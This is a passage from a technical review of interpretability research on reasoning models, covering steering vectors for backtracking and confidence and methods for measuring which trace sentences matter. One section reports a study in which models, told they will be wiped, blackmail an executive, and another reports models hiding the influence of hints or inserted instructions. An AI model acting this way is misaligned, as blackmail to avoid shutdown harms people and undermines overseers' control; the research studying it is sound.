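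The gaps are probably slightly overstated, because each model had five versions of each direction, one per benchmark, and the table shows only the version that did best on the test proposals. OLMo's confidence direction built from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, had a gap of only about 0.24. The effect exists in OLMo, but it depends more on the choice of data than is ideal.

### Two directions, one behaviour

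The asymmetry seen in the distill also held in OLMo and Qwen3, where the commitment direction hardly changed stated confidence. Some of the shortfall comes from a ceiling on the ratings, since a model that already rates its confidence at 8 can't go up by more than 1. But when Cheng and colleagues looked only at proposals with low initial ratings, the confidence direction still had a much larger effect.

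The two directions are also nearly perpendicular within each model. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122 around the layers where the confidence direction worked best. In OLMo, the logit lens gave words such as "flawless" at one end of the confidence direction and "questionable" at the other. For the commitment direction, it gave "However" and "But" at one end and the start of the tag that closes the reasoning at the other. This suggests that the commitment direction acts close to the choice of the next word, while the confidence direction acts on something earlier that influences that choice. For Qwen3 and the distill, the words at the positive end of the commitment direction were harder to interpret.

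Models may grow more confident as a trace goes on, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether the confidence direction only encodes position in the trace. They rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence groups matched for position, which removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the backtracking gap.

Two unrelated vectors produce almost the same change, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "the backtracking direction". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar result in Llama 2 7B Chat, which isn't a reasoning model. Vectors built from different styles of prompt for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Many vectors can apparently push a model towards a given output, so successful steering in a new family doesn't show that researchers have found the same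 mechanism there. Braun also stresses that a vector with a good average effect can do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. The gaps in the table are averages over 500 proposals, so they could hide this kind of variation.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models use the confidence direction on their own. They measured how strongly each unsteered activation pointed along the direction and compared this with whether the model then stopped for good. The rank correlation was 0.49 in OLMo, 0.64 in Qwen3 and zero in the distill, even though the distill responded most strongly to steering. In all three models, the measure correlated negatively with the probability of a backtracking word coming next (−0.46 to −0.68).

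Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL might strengthen the link between internal confidence and the decision to stop. The evidence is weak because the distill differs from the other two models in more than its lack of RL. Running the same measurement on OLMo's successive checkpoints could test the idea.

Probes can also succeed where steering fails. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 3 million parameters to solve an arithmetic puzzle with explicit backtracking steps. Simple probes on its activations could predict whether the solution would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace. Yet none of the extracted directions consistently improved the model's reasoning when used for steering. Correctness may be harder to steer than backtracking. Still, a probe that works in OLMo or QwQ doesn't show that steering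 would work there, which has to be tested with an intervention.

### What happens to the rest of the trace

Cheng and colleagues also measured effects beyond the probability of the next word by steering every new token after a proposal, with a strength chosen for each model so that accuracy stayed roughly constant. After proposals in the middle of a trace, adding confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average over the three models, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. Adding confidence reduced the number of further proposals by 6.2 in OLMo, 2.0 in Qwen3 and 4.4 in the distill. Subtracting it increased the number by 6.0, 4.9 and 3.3, respectively.

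Some of the suppressed rechecking was useful. The test used wrong proposals on questions that the same model had answered correctly in at least one attempt. OLMo went on to the right answer in 16% of continuations without intervention, 11% with added confidence and 18% with reduced confidence. Adding confidence also made OLMo slightly better at keeping right answers (96% against 93%), which is why overall accuracy barely changed. These figures rest on fewer than 70 proposals each, so only the direction of the change is informative. Recovery from wrong proposals also fell with added confidence in the other two models, by one percentage point in Qwen3 and three in the distill.

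Nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come, so Cheng and colleagues also steered weakly (α = 0.1) from the first token of the trace. Traces became 15.2% shorter in OLMo, 8.4% in Qwen3 and 20.0% in the distill, while average accuracy fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points. On AIME 2026, OLMo dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, though that is a difference of about six traces out of 120 (30 questions with four attempts each). Steering only after the first 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but lost at least half of the reduction in length. They think that adding confidence too early makes the model continue past steps it should revise.

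### QwQ and the smaller Qwen3 models

The evidence for QwQ comes from reflection vectors, which researchers build from whole paragraphs of checking rather than from answer proposals. Yan and colleagues applied the method they had used on the distills to QwQ-32B, adding or subtracting the vector only at the first token of each paragraph. The number of reflective paragraphs fell steadily as they subtracted more. At the strongest subtraction, QwQ used 32.4% fewer tokens on grade-school problems, and accuracy fell from 96.50% to 96.36%. On MATH-500 it used 20.9% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.34 points. Both drops are smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the vector lengthened QwQ's traces by 52% and 33% on these benchmarks, with no measurable gain.

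Steering thus carried over to QwQ, but the evidence linking reflection to uncertainty did not. Yan and colleagues' classifiers, which had predicted right answers well in the Qwen-14B distill, reached an AUC of 0.77 in the Llama distill and only 0.56 in QwQ, barely above guessing. The last layer's activation did no better in QwQ. QwQ gets so few of these problems wrong that the classifier had few errors to learn from. This may explain part of the result, but not all of it, because the 14B distill makes almost as few errors.

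Hu and colleagues then tested reflection vectors on QwQ-32B and two smaller Qwen3 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-8B. They changed the method in three ways. They removed from the vector whatever part pointed along the average activation of all reasoning text. They tried each layer separately and kept only those in which reflection fell steadily without the model collapsing into repetition. And instead of adding a fixed vector, they shrank what was already there:

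$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\, d\, d^{\top} h$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $d$ is the cleaned reflection direction, scaled to length 1. In their notation, α = 1 means no intervention. With α = 0.7, an activation with a component of 2 along $d$ keeps 1.4 of it, and an activation with no component along $d$ doesn't change. They also reran Yan and colleagues' method on all three models, which is rare in this literature. Each cell in the table below shows the change in tokens and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

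| Model | Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Yan and colleagues' | −18.6%, −1.4 | −7.0%, −2.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Hu and colleagues' | −26.4%, −0.8 | −15.8%, −2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yan and colleagues' | −13.9%, −1.0 | −17.7%, −1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hu and colleagues' | −21.8%, −0.1 | −21.0%, −1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yan and colleagues' | +2.4%, 0.0 | −2.3%, −1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hu and colleagues' | −6.6%, −0.4 | −9.6%, −1.5 |

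Qwen3-8B is an exception. The older method had almost no effect on it, and only 2 of the 34 layers that Hu and colleagues tried passed their test, against 14 of 44 in the 30B model. It isn't clear why Qwen3-8B responds so weakly. Small size alone doesn't explain it, because Yan and colleagues cut the tokens of the much smaller 1.5B distill by 60% on grade-school problems. Training might matter, since Qwen3-8B was trained partly by on-policy distillation and the R1 distills by plain imitation, but the 30B model had the same training as Qwen3-8B and responded well.

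In the 30B model, the layers that passed most reliably were between 36 and 45 of 48. The best site in Qwen3 32B is about as late, so the late position seems to be typical of Qwen3 and not to depend on one recipe.

Unsteered QwQ scored 75.6% on MATH-500 in Hu and colleagues' runs and 93.1% in Yan and colleagues'. The gap probably reflects how the two groups prompted the model or extracted its answers. They may also have used different weights, since Yan and colleagues cite the November 2024 preview and Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 release. The vectors reduced reflection in both studies, which is somewhat reassuring, but the accuracy losses aren't comparable.

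The earlier steering studies left the average reasoning activation in their vectors. When Hu and colleagues did the same, token use on GPQA fell by 43.4% instead of 20.9%, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. The accuracy drop is only seven questions out of 198, but it suggests that ordinary difference-of-means vectors remove some general reasoning as well. Yan and colleagues' token counts also suggest this. In the 1.5B and 7B distills, their strongest setting cut reflective text by 75% to 85% and the remaining text by 34% to 44%.

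The accuracy cost may be larger than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues picked α = 0.7 after seeing results on these benchmarks. They then fixed the whole procedure before running it on 500 new maths problems. The token saving held up at 21.0%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a lower confidence bound of −1.69, so they couldn't rule out a loss larger than their one-point limit. All three of their models belong to the Qwen family, and they say transfer beyond it remains untested.

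### Scale, up to the full DeepSeek-R1

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of scale most directly, using three Qwen distills that DeepSeek had trained in the same way. All three reflected in 20% to 23% of paragraphs. With reflection suppressed most strongly on grade-school problems, the 1.5B model lost 1.57 points of accuracy, the 7B model 0.89 and the 14B model 0.08, while tokens fell by 60%, 47% and 43%. Yan and colleagues divide the token savings by the accuracy losses, get ratios of 39, 53 and 540, and conclude that larger models have more redundant reflection.

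The order is believable, but the figure of 540 isn't, because it comes from dividing by a loss of 0.08 points, and the 14B model's accuracy varies by 0.2 points or more from run to run. The 14B model also solves 95% of these problems, so it has little to correct. On the harder MATH-500, the same suppression lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points. Some of the apparent effect of scale may come from how easy the problems are for each model.

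There is little evidence about directions in models above 32 billion parameters. None of these groups steered the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is expensive to run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained sparse autoencoders on it. These are small networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, much as a crosscoder does for two models at once. Researchers could search these features for one related to backtracking, but that would not repeat the experiments on the smaller models, which used the difference-of-means method.

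The full-size model's behaviour in its traces is better documented. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models, ranging in size from 7B parameters to DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated release of the full-size R1. The others included Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two of the original R1 distills. The researchers collected 3,427 traces per model on five maths benchmarks, used a language model to locate the candidate answers in each trace, and treated the text between two successive candidates as one reflection. Human checkers reviewed 426 of the extractions and judged 94% correct.

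In every model, more than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, whether right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The full-size R1 therefore behaves like its distills in this respect, but so do models from other developers, so the resemblance is poor evidence for a shared mechanism.

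### How often rechecking changes an answer

Cheng and colleagues reached a similar result by counting whole traces instead of reflections. They found only one distinct answer in 84% of OLMo's traces, 89% of Qwen3's and 88% of the distill's, though the models repeated that answer 8.6, 6.0 and 4.7 times on average. The two papers' percentages shouldn't match exactly, because a trace with many confirmations adds many reflections to Kang and colleagues' count but only one trace to Cheng and colleagues'. The results still agree across eleven model runs and two methods, which matters more than an exact match.

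Both counts start only once the model has proposed an answer, so neither includes cases where a model drops a wrong substitution halfway through an integral. Much of the backtracking in the traces Ward and colleagues studied could well be of this kind. The finding that late rechecking rarely changes the answer therefore doesn't show that backtracking is useless, and the accuracy OLMo lost to early steering suggests that some of it helps.

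Training on traces with more rechecks seems to improve a model's first answers rather than teach it to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues cut traces off at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and had the original model finish each one. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version, with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for only 0.3. They hypothesise that traces with many rechecks help by showing the model several routes to the same result.

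### Counting backtracking

These studies measure backtracking with keywords, language-model judges or the probability of the next word, and the choice affects what counts as a replication. Yan and colleagues used four phrases, including "wait" and "double-check". When they had Qwen3-32B judge 28,413 paragraphs from the Llama distill, it agreed with the keywords on 87.3% of them, mainly because most paragraphs contain no reflection. The judge accepted 65% of the paragraphs the keywords picked out, and the keywords found only 59% of those the judge picked out. The keywords missed phrases such as "Hold on, is that right?", and a keyword in the middle of a check was counted as the start of a new one.

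The vectors were less sensitive to label noise. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the judge's labels, and its cosine similarity to the keyword version averaged 0.81. Both versions lowered reflection to a similar degree, though on MATH-500 the judge's version saved more tokens and left accuracy 1.6 points lower. Noisy labels seem acceptable for building a vector, but they are a bigger problem when keyword counts are the outcome, particularly when those counts are used to compare model families.

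In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each word was to open a new paragraph in traces with right and wrong answers. In the 32B Qwen distill, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in traces with right answers and 25.8% in those with wrong ones, the largest difference of any word. In QwQ, the largest difference was for "Alternatively", at 7.8% and 17.8%, and "Wait" wasn't among the five words most associated with errors. The pattern barely changed between the 7B, 14B and 32B distills, so it depends more on the training recipe than on the size of the model. Counting only "Wait" in both families will understate how much QwQ reconsiders.

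The word "wait" can also serve different purposes within one trace. Hwang and colleagues stopped traces at successive points, asked the model for an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of the correct one, which often rises suddenly. They call a "wait" before the sharpest rise a rethink, since the model is usually still looking for a solution ("Wait, but actually..."), and a "wait" after it a recall, since the model is checking something it has already settled. A vector that mostly removes recalls would shorten traces without lowering accuracy, while one that mostly removes rethinks would lower it, but counting keywords would not distinguish the two.

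Next-token probability is also an imperfect measure of backtracking, as one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments shows. At proposals after which the model was about to backtrack, they either steered towards confidence with α = 1 or inserted a sentence in which the model declares that it is sure. In OLMo, steering cut the probability of a backtracking word by 48 points, while the inserted sentence cut it by only 3. But the inserted sentence raised the share of traces that ended within the next 128 tokens by 16 points, compared with 10 for steering. The order of the two effects also reversed between these measures in the other two models. A steered model can begin with "So" instead of "Wait" and still go on checking. The gaps of 0.556 to 0.814 are therefore good evidence that the directions have an effect, but weaker evidence of how much less the models rethink.

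### The test on the base model

Ward and colleagues found that a direction taken from base Llama makes the R1 distill backtrack but does not make base Llama backtrack. None of these replications tests this more surprising half of their result. Cheng, Yan, Hu and their colleagues all steered finished reasoning models, so their experiments don't show whether Qwen3 or OLMo 3 acquired its backtracking direction during pretraining or later.

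An outsider can't run this test on Qwen3 32B because Alibaba hasn't released the base model. It did release base models for the smaller Qwen3 models, but Qwen3-8B, the obvious candidate, hardly responded to steering. OLMo 3 is the better choice. A researcher could run the Think model's traces through the base model, compute the vector from the base activations, and add it to the base model and to the checkpoints after SFT, preference tuning and RL. If the vector had no effect on the base model but worked right after SFT, imitation would be enough to connect it to backtracking, as it apparently was in the R1 distills. If it began to work only after RL, Ward and colleagues' account would need a different explanation for OLMo.

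## Which sentences of a reasoning trace matter, model by model

Steering experiments show what makes a model reconsider, but not whether reconsidering, or anything else in the trace, decides the final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) proposed three ways to measure how much each sentence matters. They found that the most influential sentences, which they call thought anchors, typically state a plan or express doubt.

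"Thought Anchors" studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model attempted each of 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark ten times, and the study used ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Problems in this range are the most informative because a sentence can change the answer only if the answer isn't already settled. For each problem, the study kept one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The analysis excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of new attempts to finish the trace gave the same answer.

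GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types, using a scheme adapted from Venhoff and colleagues' labels. Calculations made up 32.7% of the sentences, recalled facts 20.1%, and plans 15.5%. Another 14.0% were "uncertainty management", the type that includes backtracking.

### Resampling

To test whether sentence 13 of a trace matters, the researchers cut the trace just before it and have the model write the rest 100 times. Then they do the same with the trace cut just after sentence 13. They call each continuation a rollout. If the two sets of rollouts end in different answers, sentence 13 made a difference.

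When the model restarts just before sentence 13, it often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a rollout can't show what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore filter the rollouts by meaning. A small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and they keep only the rollouts whose new sentence has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the original. This was the median in their data, so about half of the replacements pass. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

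$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is the one the model wrote in its place. $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer of a rollout without the original sentence, and $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer of a rollout with it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

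Suppose 40% of rollouts answer 19 and 60% answer 20 without the sentence, while 90% answer 19 and 10% answer 20 with it. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = −0.32 + 1.08, or about 0.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is large, since two samples of 100 rollouts from the same two-way distribution would differ by about 0.01 nats through chance alone. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them gives 0.55. If an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, the formula gives infinity, so anyone computing it has to smooth the counts.

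The rollouts that start after sentence 13 also serve as the rollouts that start before sentence 14, so each sentence needs 100 rollouts instead of 200. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400. If a typical rollout is half as long as a full trace, that is about 30 million tokens per trace.

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the share jumps. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentence 13, the model sometimes wrote "Let me think about the conversion process", and in the example they give, that rollout ended with the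 wrong answer.

Across all 20 traces, plans and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. In forced answering, an older method, researchers interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and measure how much each sentence shifts those answers. When Bogdan and colleagues used this method, with 100 forced answers per sentence, calculations ranked highest instead.

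The two rankings are compatible. Forced answering gives the credit to the arithmetic and shows no jump at sentence 13, because a model that has to answer at once can't give 19 bits until it has done the arithmetic. Resampling gives most of the credit to the decision to convert to decimal, because a model that has made this decision will nearly always do the arithmetic.

The meaning filter could have distorted the ranking. When the model rewrites a calculation, it usually produces much the same sentence, so fewer rollouts pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten rollouts are noisy. But calculations rank low even though small samples tend to inflate KL divergence, which would overstate their importance.

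### Receiver heads

The researchers suspected that later tokens would attend more to important sentences, and that particular attention heads would be responsible. For each of the model's 1,920 heads, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences. They then computed how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, leaving out the closest sentences because every head attends strongly to them.

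A head that concentrates on a few sentences gives them much higher scores than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues measured this concentration with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. If one of ten sentences has a high score and the other nine share a low one, the kurtosis is about 8.1. If five have the high score and five the low one, it is 1. Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis.

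Each head's kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so being a receiver head is a fairly stable property across problems. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

Position in the trace may explain some of the agreement. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but all the sentences that follow it are close by, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Their exploratory checks found no sign that position undermines the results, but their only correction was to leave out the closest sentences.

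Receiver heads attended most to plans, uncertainty sentences and self-checks, and little to calculations. Plans and uncertainty sentences also have high importance when measured by resampling, but self-checks have low importance. So a self-check can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that rechecking after the first answer usually confirms it.

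### Attention suppression

Neither method directly shows which later sentences a given sentence affects. To measure this, the researchers block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and rerun the model on the same trace. They use KL divergence to compare the predicted probabilities at each later token with the normal ones, then average the logarithms of the divergences over each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence gives a table of each sentence's effect on every later one.

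In the base-16 problem, the table links sentence 12, where the model expresses doubt about its answer of 20 bits, to sentence 43, where it calculates 19. It also links sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model looks for the reason the two answers differ. However, models don't see text with gaps in it during training, so some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the unusual input.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the three methods using rank correlations, computed within each trace and then averaged. Receiver-head scores correlated at 0.19 with suppression effects and at 0.22 with resampling effects. Suppression and resampling correlated at 0.20 over all pairs of sentences and at 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The correlations were positive in nearly all traces (18 or 19 of 20 where they give a count), so the methods partly agree, but a correlation of 0.2 means that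 one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

Weak agreement among the three methods is partly expected, because resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads to, while suppression is meant to isolate the direct effect. Resampling is also noisy. But the low correlations mean that a researcher who can run only one method when replicating a finding on a new model can't assume the other two would give similar results.

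Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, tested suppression differently on QwQ-32B. They split traces into small steps and labeled the links between them with 14 types, such as inferring from a step or verifying it. Human annotators agreed closely on the links in 31 traces, and language models then annotated 1,260 more.

On QwQ's traces for AIME problems, the suppression scores were better than chance at predicting which steps were linked, but not significantly better than guessing that each step depends on the ones just before it. The language models' links are imperfect (their F1 score against the human links, which balances missed and false links, was 0.646), which would make any real relationship harder to detect. The scores may also be accurate, and the annotators may have marked connections that a reader sees but QwQ doesn't use. Either way, suppression scores in QwQ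 seem to reflect the distance between steps more than logical dependence.

### The base model and the ablation

If receiver heads help a reasoning model reason, they should be weaker in its base model. Bogdan and colleagues ran the distill's traces through base Qwen-14B and identified that model's own receiver heads. The highest-scoring sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the distill as in the base model. They found no difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and called the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The two distills learned from the same teacher, so reasoning training evidently doesn't always strengthen these heads.

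They also tested whether the heads matter by switching them off. They chose 32 maths problems of medium difficulty and ran the model 16 times on each. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers, so that the choice of layer couldn't explain any difference. With no heads switched off, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Other heads |
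|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads had no significant effect, whether they were receiver heads or controls. At 512 heads, the difference between the two conditions was significant (p = 0.02). Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the effect only becomes clear once more than a quarter of the model's heads are switched off and even the control has lost over a third of its accuracy. This is far from showing that reasoning depends on a small set of heads. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to recover.

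### Other distills

The appendices repeat two of the three methods on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten problems and again 20 traces. Plans and uncertainty sentences again had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. The model also had receiver heads, which attended more to the same three types of sentence. These heads become more common in later layers of the Qwen distill but not of the Llama distill.

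To get clear differences between sentence types in the Llama distill, the researchers averaged over its 64 strongest receiver heads instead of 16. This probably makes the result look a little stronger than it is, though the differences were significant in all six comparisons they ran. They didn't repeat the attention suppression experiment.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the receiver-head method to traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another model in this group. Many of the high-scoring sentences were again plans or reflections. All three models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so this result adds little evidence about other model families.

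*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes "reasoning-focus heads" in three R1 distills. These are the heads with the most attention from the final answer back to the reasoning, and their attention moves along the trace as the model writes its answer. Receiver heads keep returning to the same few sentences, so finding reasoning-focus heads in a new model would not be evidence that it has receiver heads.

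### Larger models and a different task

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have since applied resampling to much larger models in *Thought Branches*, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA's reasoning model built on Llama 3.1), and to a model identified only as "qwen-32b". They collected 20 traces per model and ran 100 rollouts per sentence, as in the original study. But all the traces came from a single role-play prompt rather than from maths problems. The model plays an email assistant that learns it will be wiped at 5pm and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers kept traces that ended in blackmail and had a language model sort the outcome of each rollout into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

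The ranking of sentence types by counterfactual importance did not carry over, since every type scored roughly the same in all four models. Macar and colleagues attribute this to removed ideas often coming back a few sentences later. They introduced a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which keeps only rollouts where nothing similar to the removed sentence reappears anywhere.

The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose the model blackmails in 90% of rollouts when its reasoning includes a sentence stating a certain plan. When the researchers remove that sentence, the model comes up with the plan again in 80 of 100 rollouts and still blackmails in 90% of those. In the other 20, the plan never returns and the model blackmails in 10%. The overall blackmail rate after removal is 74%, which gives an importance of 0.10 nats. Counting only the 20 rollouts without the plan gives 1.76 nats.

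Plans scored notably high under the stricter measure. Statements about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats and were the easiest sentences to remove permanently.

This is imperfect support for the original finding, because the stricter measure selects rollouts by what the model writes after the edit. A rollout in which the model never plans to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, so some of the high score for plans comes from how the measure is defined. The low score for survival statements is easier to trust, because permanently removing them hardly changed the outcome.

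Macar and colleagues also used different sentence types, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, planning and stressing urgency, with no separate type for uncertainty or calculation. Half of the original claim was that uncertainty sentences matter more than calculations, and their results can't show whether this holds in Qwen3 or the full-size R1. They did not look for receiver heads in any of the four models.

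The nearest evidence from other model families for the claim about doubt comes from reading traces. Lee and colleagues found that QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B check a step in the middle of their reasoning about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the correction was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original step. The corrections contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

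The counts of late rechecking by Kang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues leave out mid-trace checks like these, which seem more useful than late rechecks. Expressions of doubt could therefore plausibly score highly in these models too. But Lee and colleagues measured only how the text fits together, and nobody removed expressions of doubt to see whether the answer changed.

They also compared how often each combination of step type and link occurs in different models. On a scale where 0 means identical, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.010, while the non-reasoning models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differed by 0.083. gpt-oss-120B also resembled the other two reasoning models. Reasoning models thus organise their traces similarly, which is the weakest of the four kinds of recurrence set out at the start.

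### A few decisive sentences or many small pushes

Macar and colleagues found an exception to the idea of thought anchors, which suggests that a few sentences settle the outcome. The exception was in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the source of the original evidence. The researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

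They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of that trace, and had it finish the trace 100 times. The longer the part they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

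Something similar appears in Qwen3-8B, which Macar and colleagues asked to decide whether to interview job candidates. They used a design that takes less compute, in which they generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, resampled each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces, instead of resampling one trace many times.

The largest single effect came from a sentence restating that the model only has to decide whether to interview the candidate. For one résumé, this sentence raised the rate of "yes" answers by 7.5 percentage points, while most other groups of sentences changed it by less than three. Sentences that frame the task in this way are close to what Bogdan and colleagues call plans, but Macar and colleagues didn't rank the sentences by type.

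How concentrated influence is among a trace's sentences depends on the task. In a maths problem, choosing to convert to decimal can make the right answer nearly certain. No single step does this in a hiring decision or when a hint nudges the model's answer. Averaging over a whole trace can hide either pattern. A fair comparison of model families would need to give every model the same problems, at a difficulty where each succeeds about half the time.

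### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in the access they require, which largely decides where researchers can repeat them.

| Method | Access needed | Work for a 144-sentence trace |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | Raw trace; continuing from a chosen point | 14,400 short answers |
| Resampling | Raw trace; continuing from a chosen point | 14,400 rollouts |
| Receiver heads | Reading attention weights | One pass over the trace |
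| Attention suppression | Changing attention inside the model; token probabilities | One pass per sentence, plus a normal one |
| Deleting the sentence from the text | Choosing the earlier text; token probabilities | One pass per sentence, plus a normal one |

The last row is a variant of suppression that needs no access to the model's internals. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes both versions and notes that both measure how the predictions at a later position change, which isn't quite the same as how much the earlier sentence contributed to the words the model actually wrote there.

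Resampling doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it can be run on a hosted model if the service shows the raw trace and lets the user supply the start of a trace for the model to continue. This is probably why researchers have applied resampling to the full-size R1, while published receiver-head results come from its distilled versions. The main obstacle is the amount of computation resampling takes, and Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring models in use.

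Writing a new sentence into the trace by hand takes less compute than resampling, and it can have a large effect. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists with an obvious entry, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the trace an instruction to leave that entry out, with either a hostile or a plausible reason. Without the insertion, all three models included the entry more than 99% of the time. With the hostile reason, DeepSeek-R1 included it 26% of the time, and Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B each included it about 8% of the time. With the plausible reason, the rates were 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 7% for Qwen3-235B and 14% for Qwen3-8B.

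A single sentence in the trace can therefore determine the answer in all three models, though it has less effect on the full-size R1 than on the Qwen models. But the sentence is a direct order about the answer, which none of the models would normally write, so the experiment doesn't show which of a model's own sentences matter.

Macar and colleagues tested milder edits in the blackmail scenario, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. The advantage was less clear on maths problems, where the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own. Inserting sentences by hand is therefore not a reliable substitute for resampling, and how misleading the results are depends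 on the task.

Where the text is inserted also matters. When Hao and colleagues put the same instruction in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user. It treated the decision as its own only when the text was inside the trace. Changing only the prompt is therefore a different experiment. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't access their thinking tokens.

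The next table shows how far each model has been covered. "Not tested" means that no published test seems to exist.

| Model | Sample | Ranking of sentence types | Receiver heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 traces, ten maths problems | Plans and doubt above calculation and recall | Found; sharper than in the base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20 traces, same problems | Same as in the Qwen distill | Found; no sharper than in the base model |
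| Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Nemotron Ultra, "qwen-32b" | 20 traces each, one blackmail prompt | Flat; plans highest only under the stricter measure | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 traces per résumé and name | Not ranked by type | Not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 30 AIME problems, suppression only | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120B | Structure of the text only | Not tested | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 | None | Not tested | Not tested |

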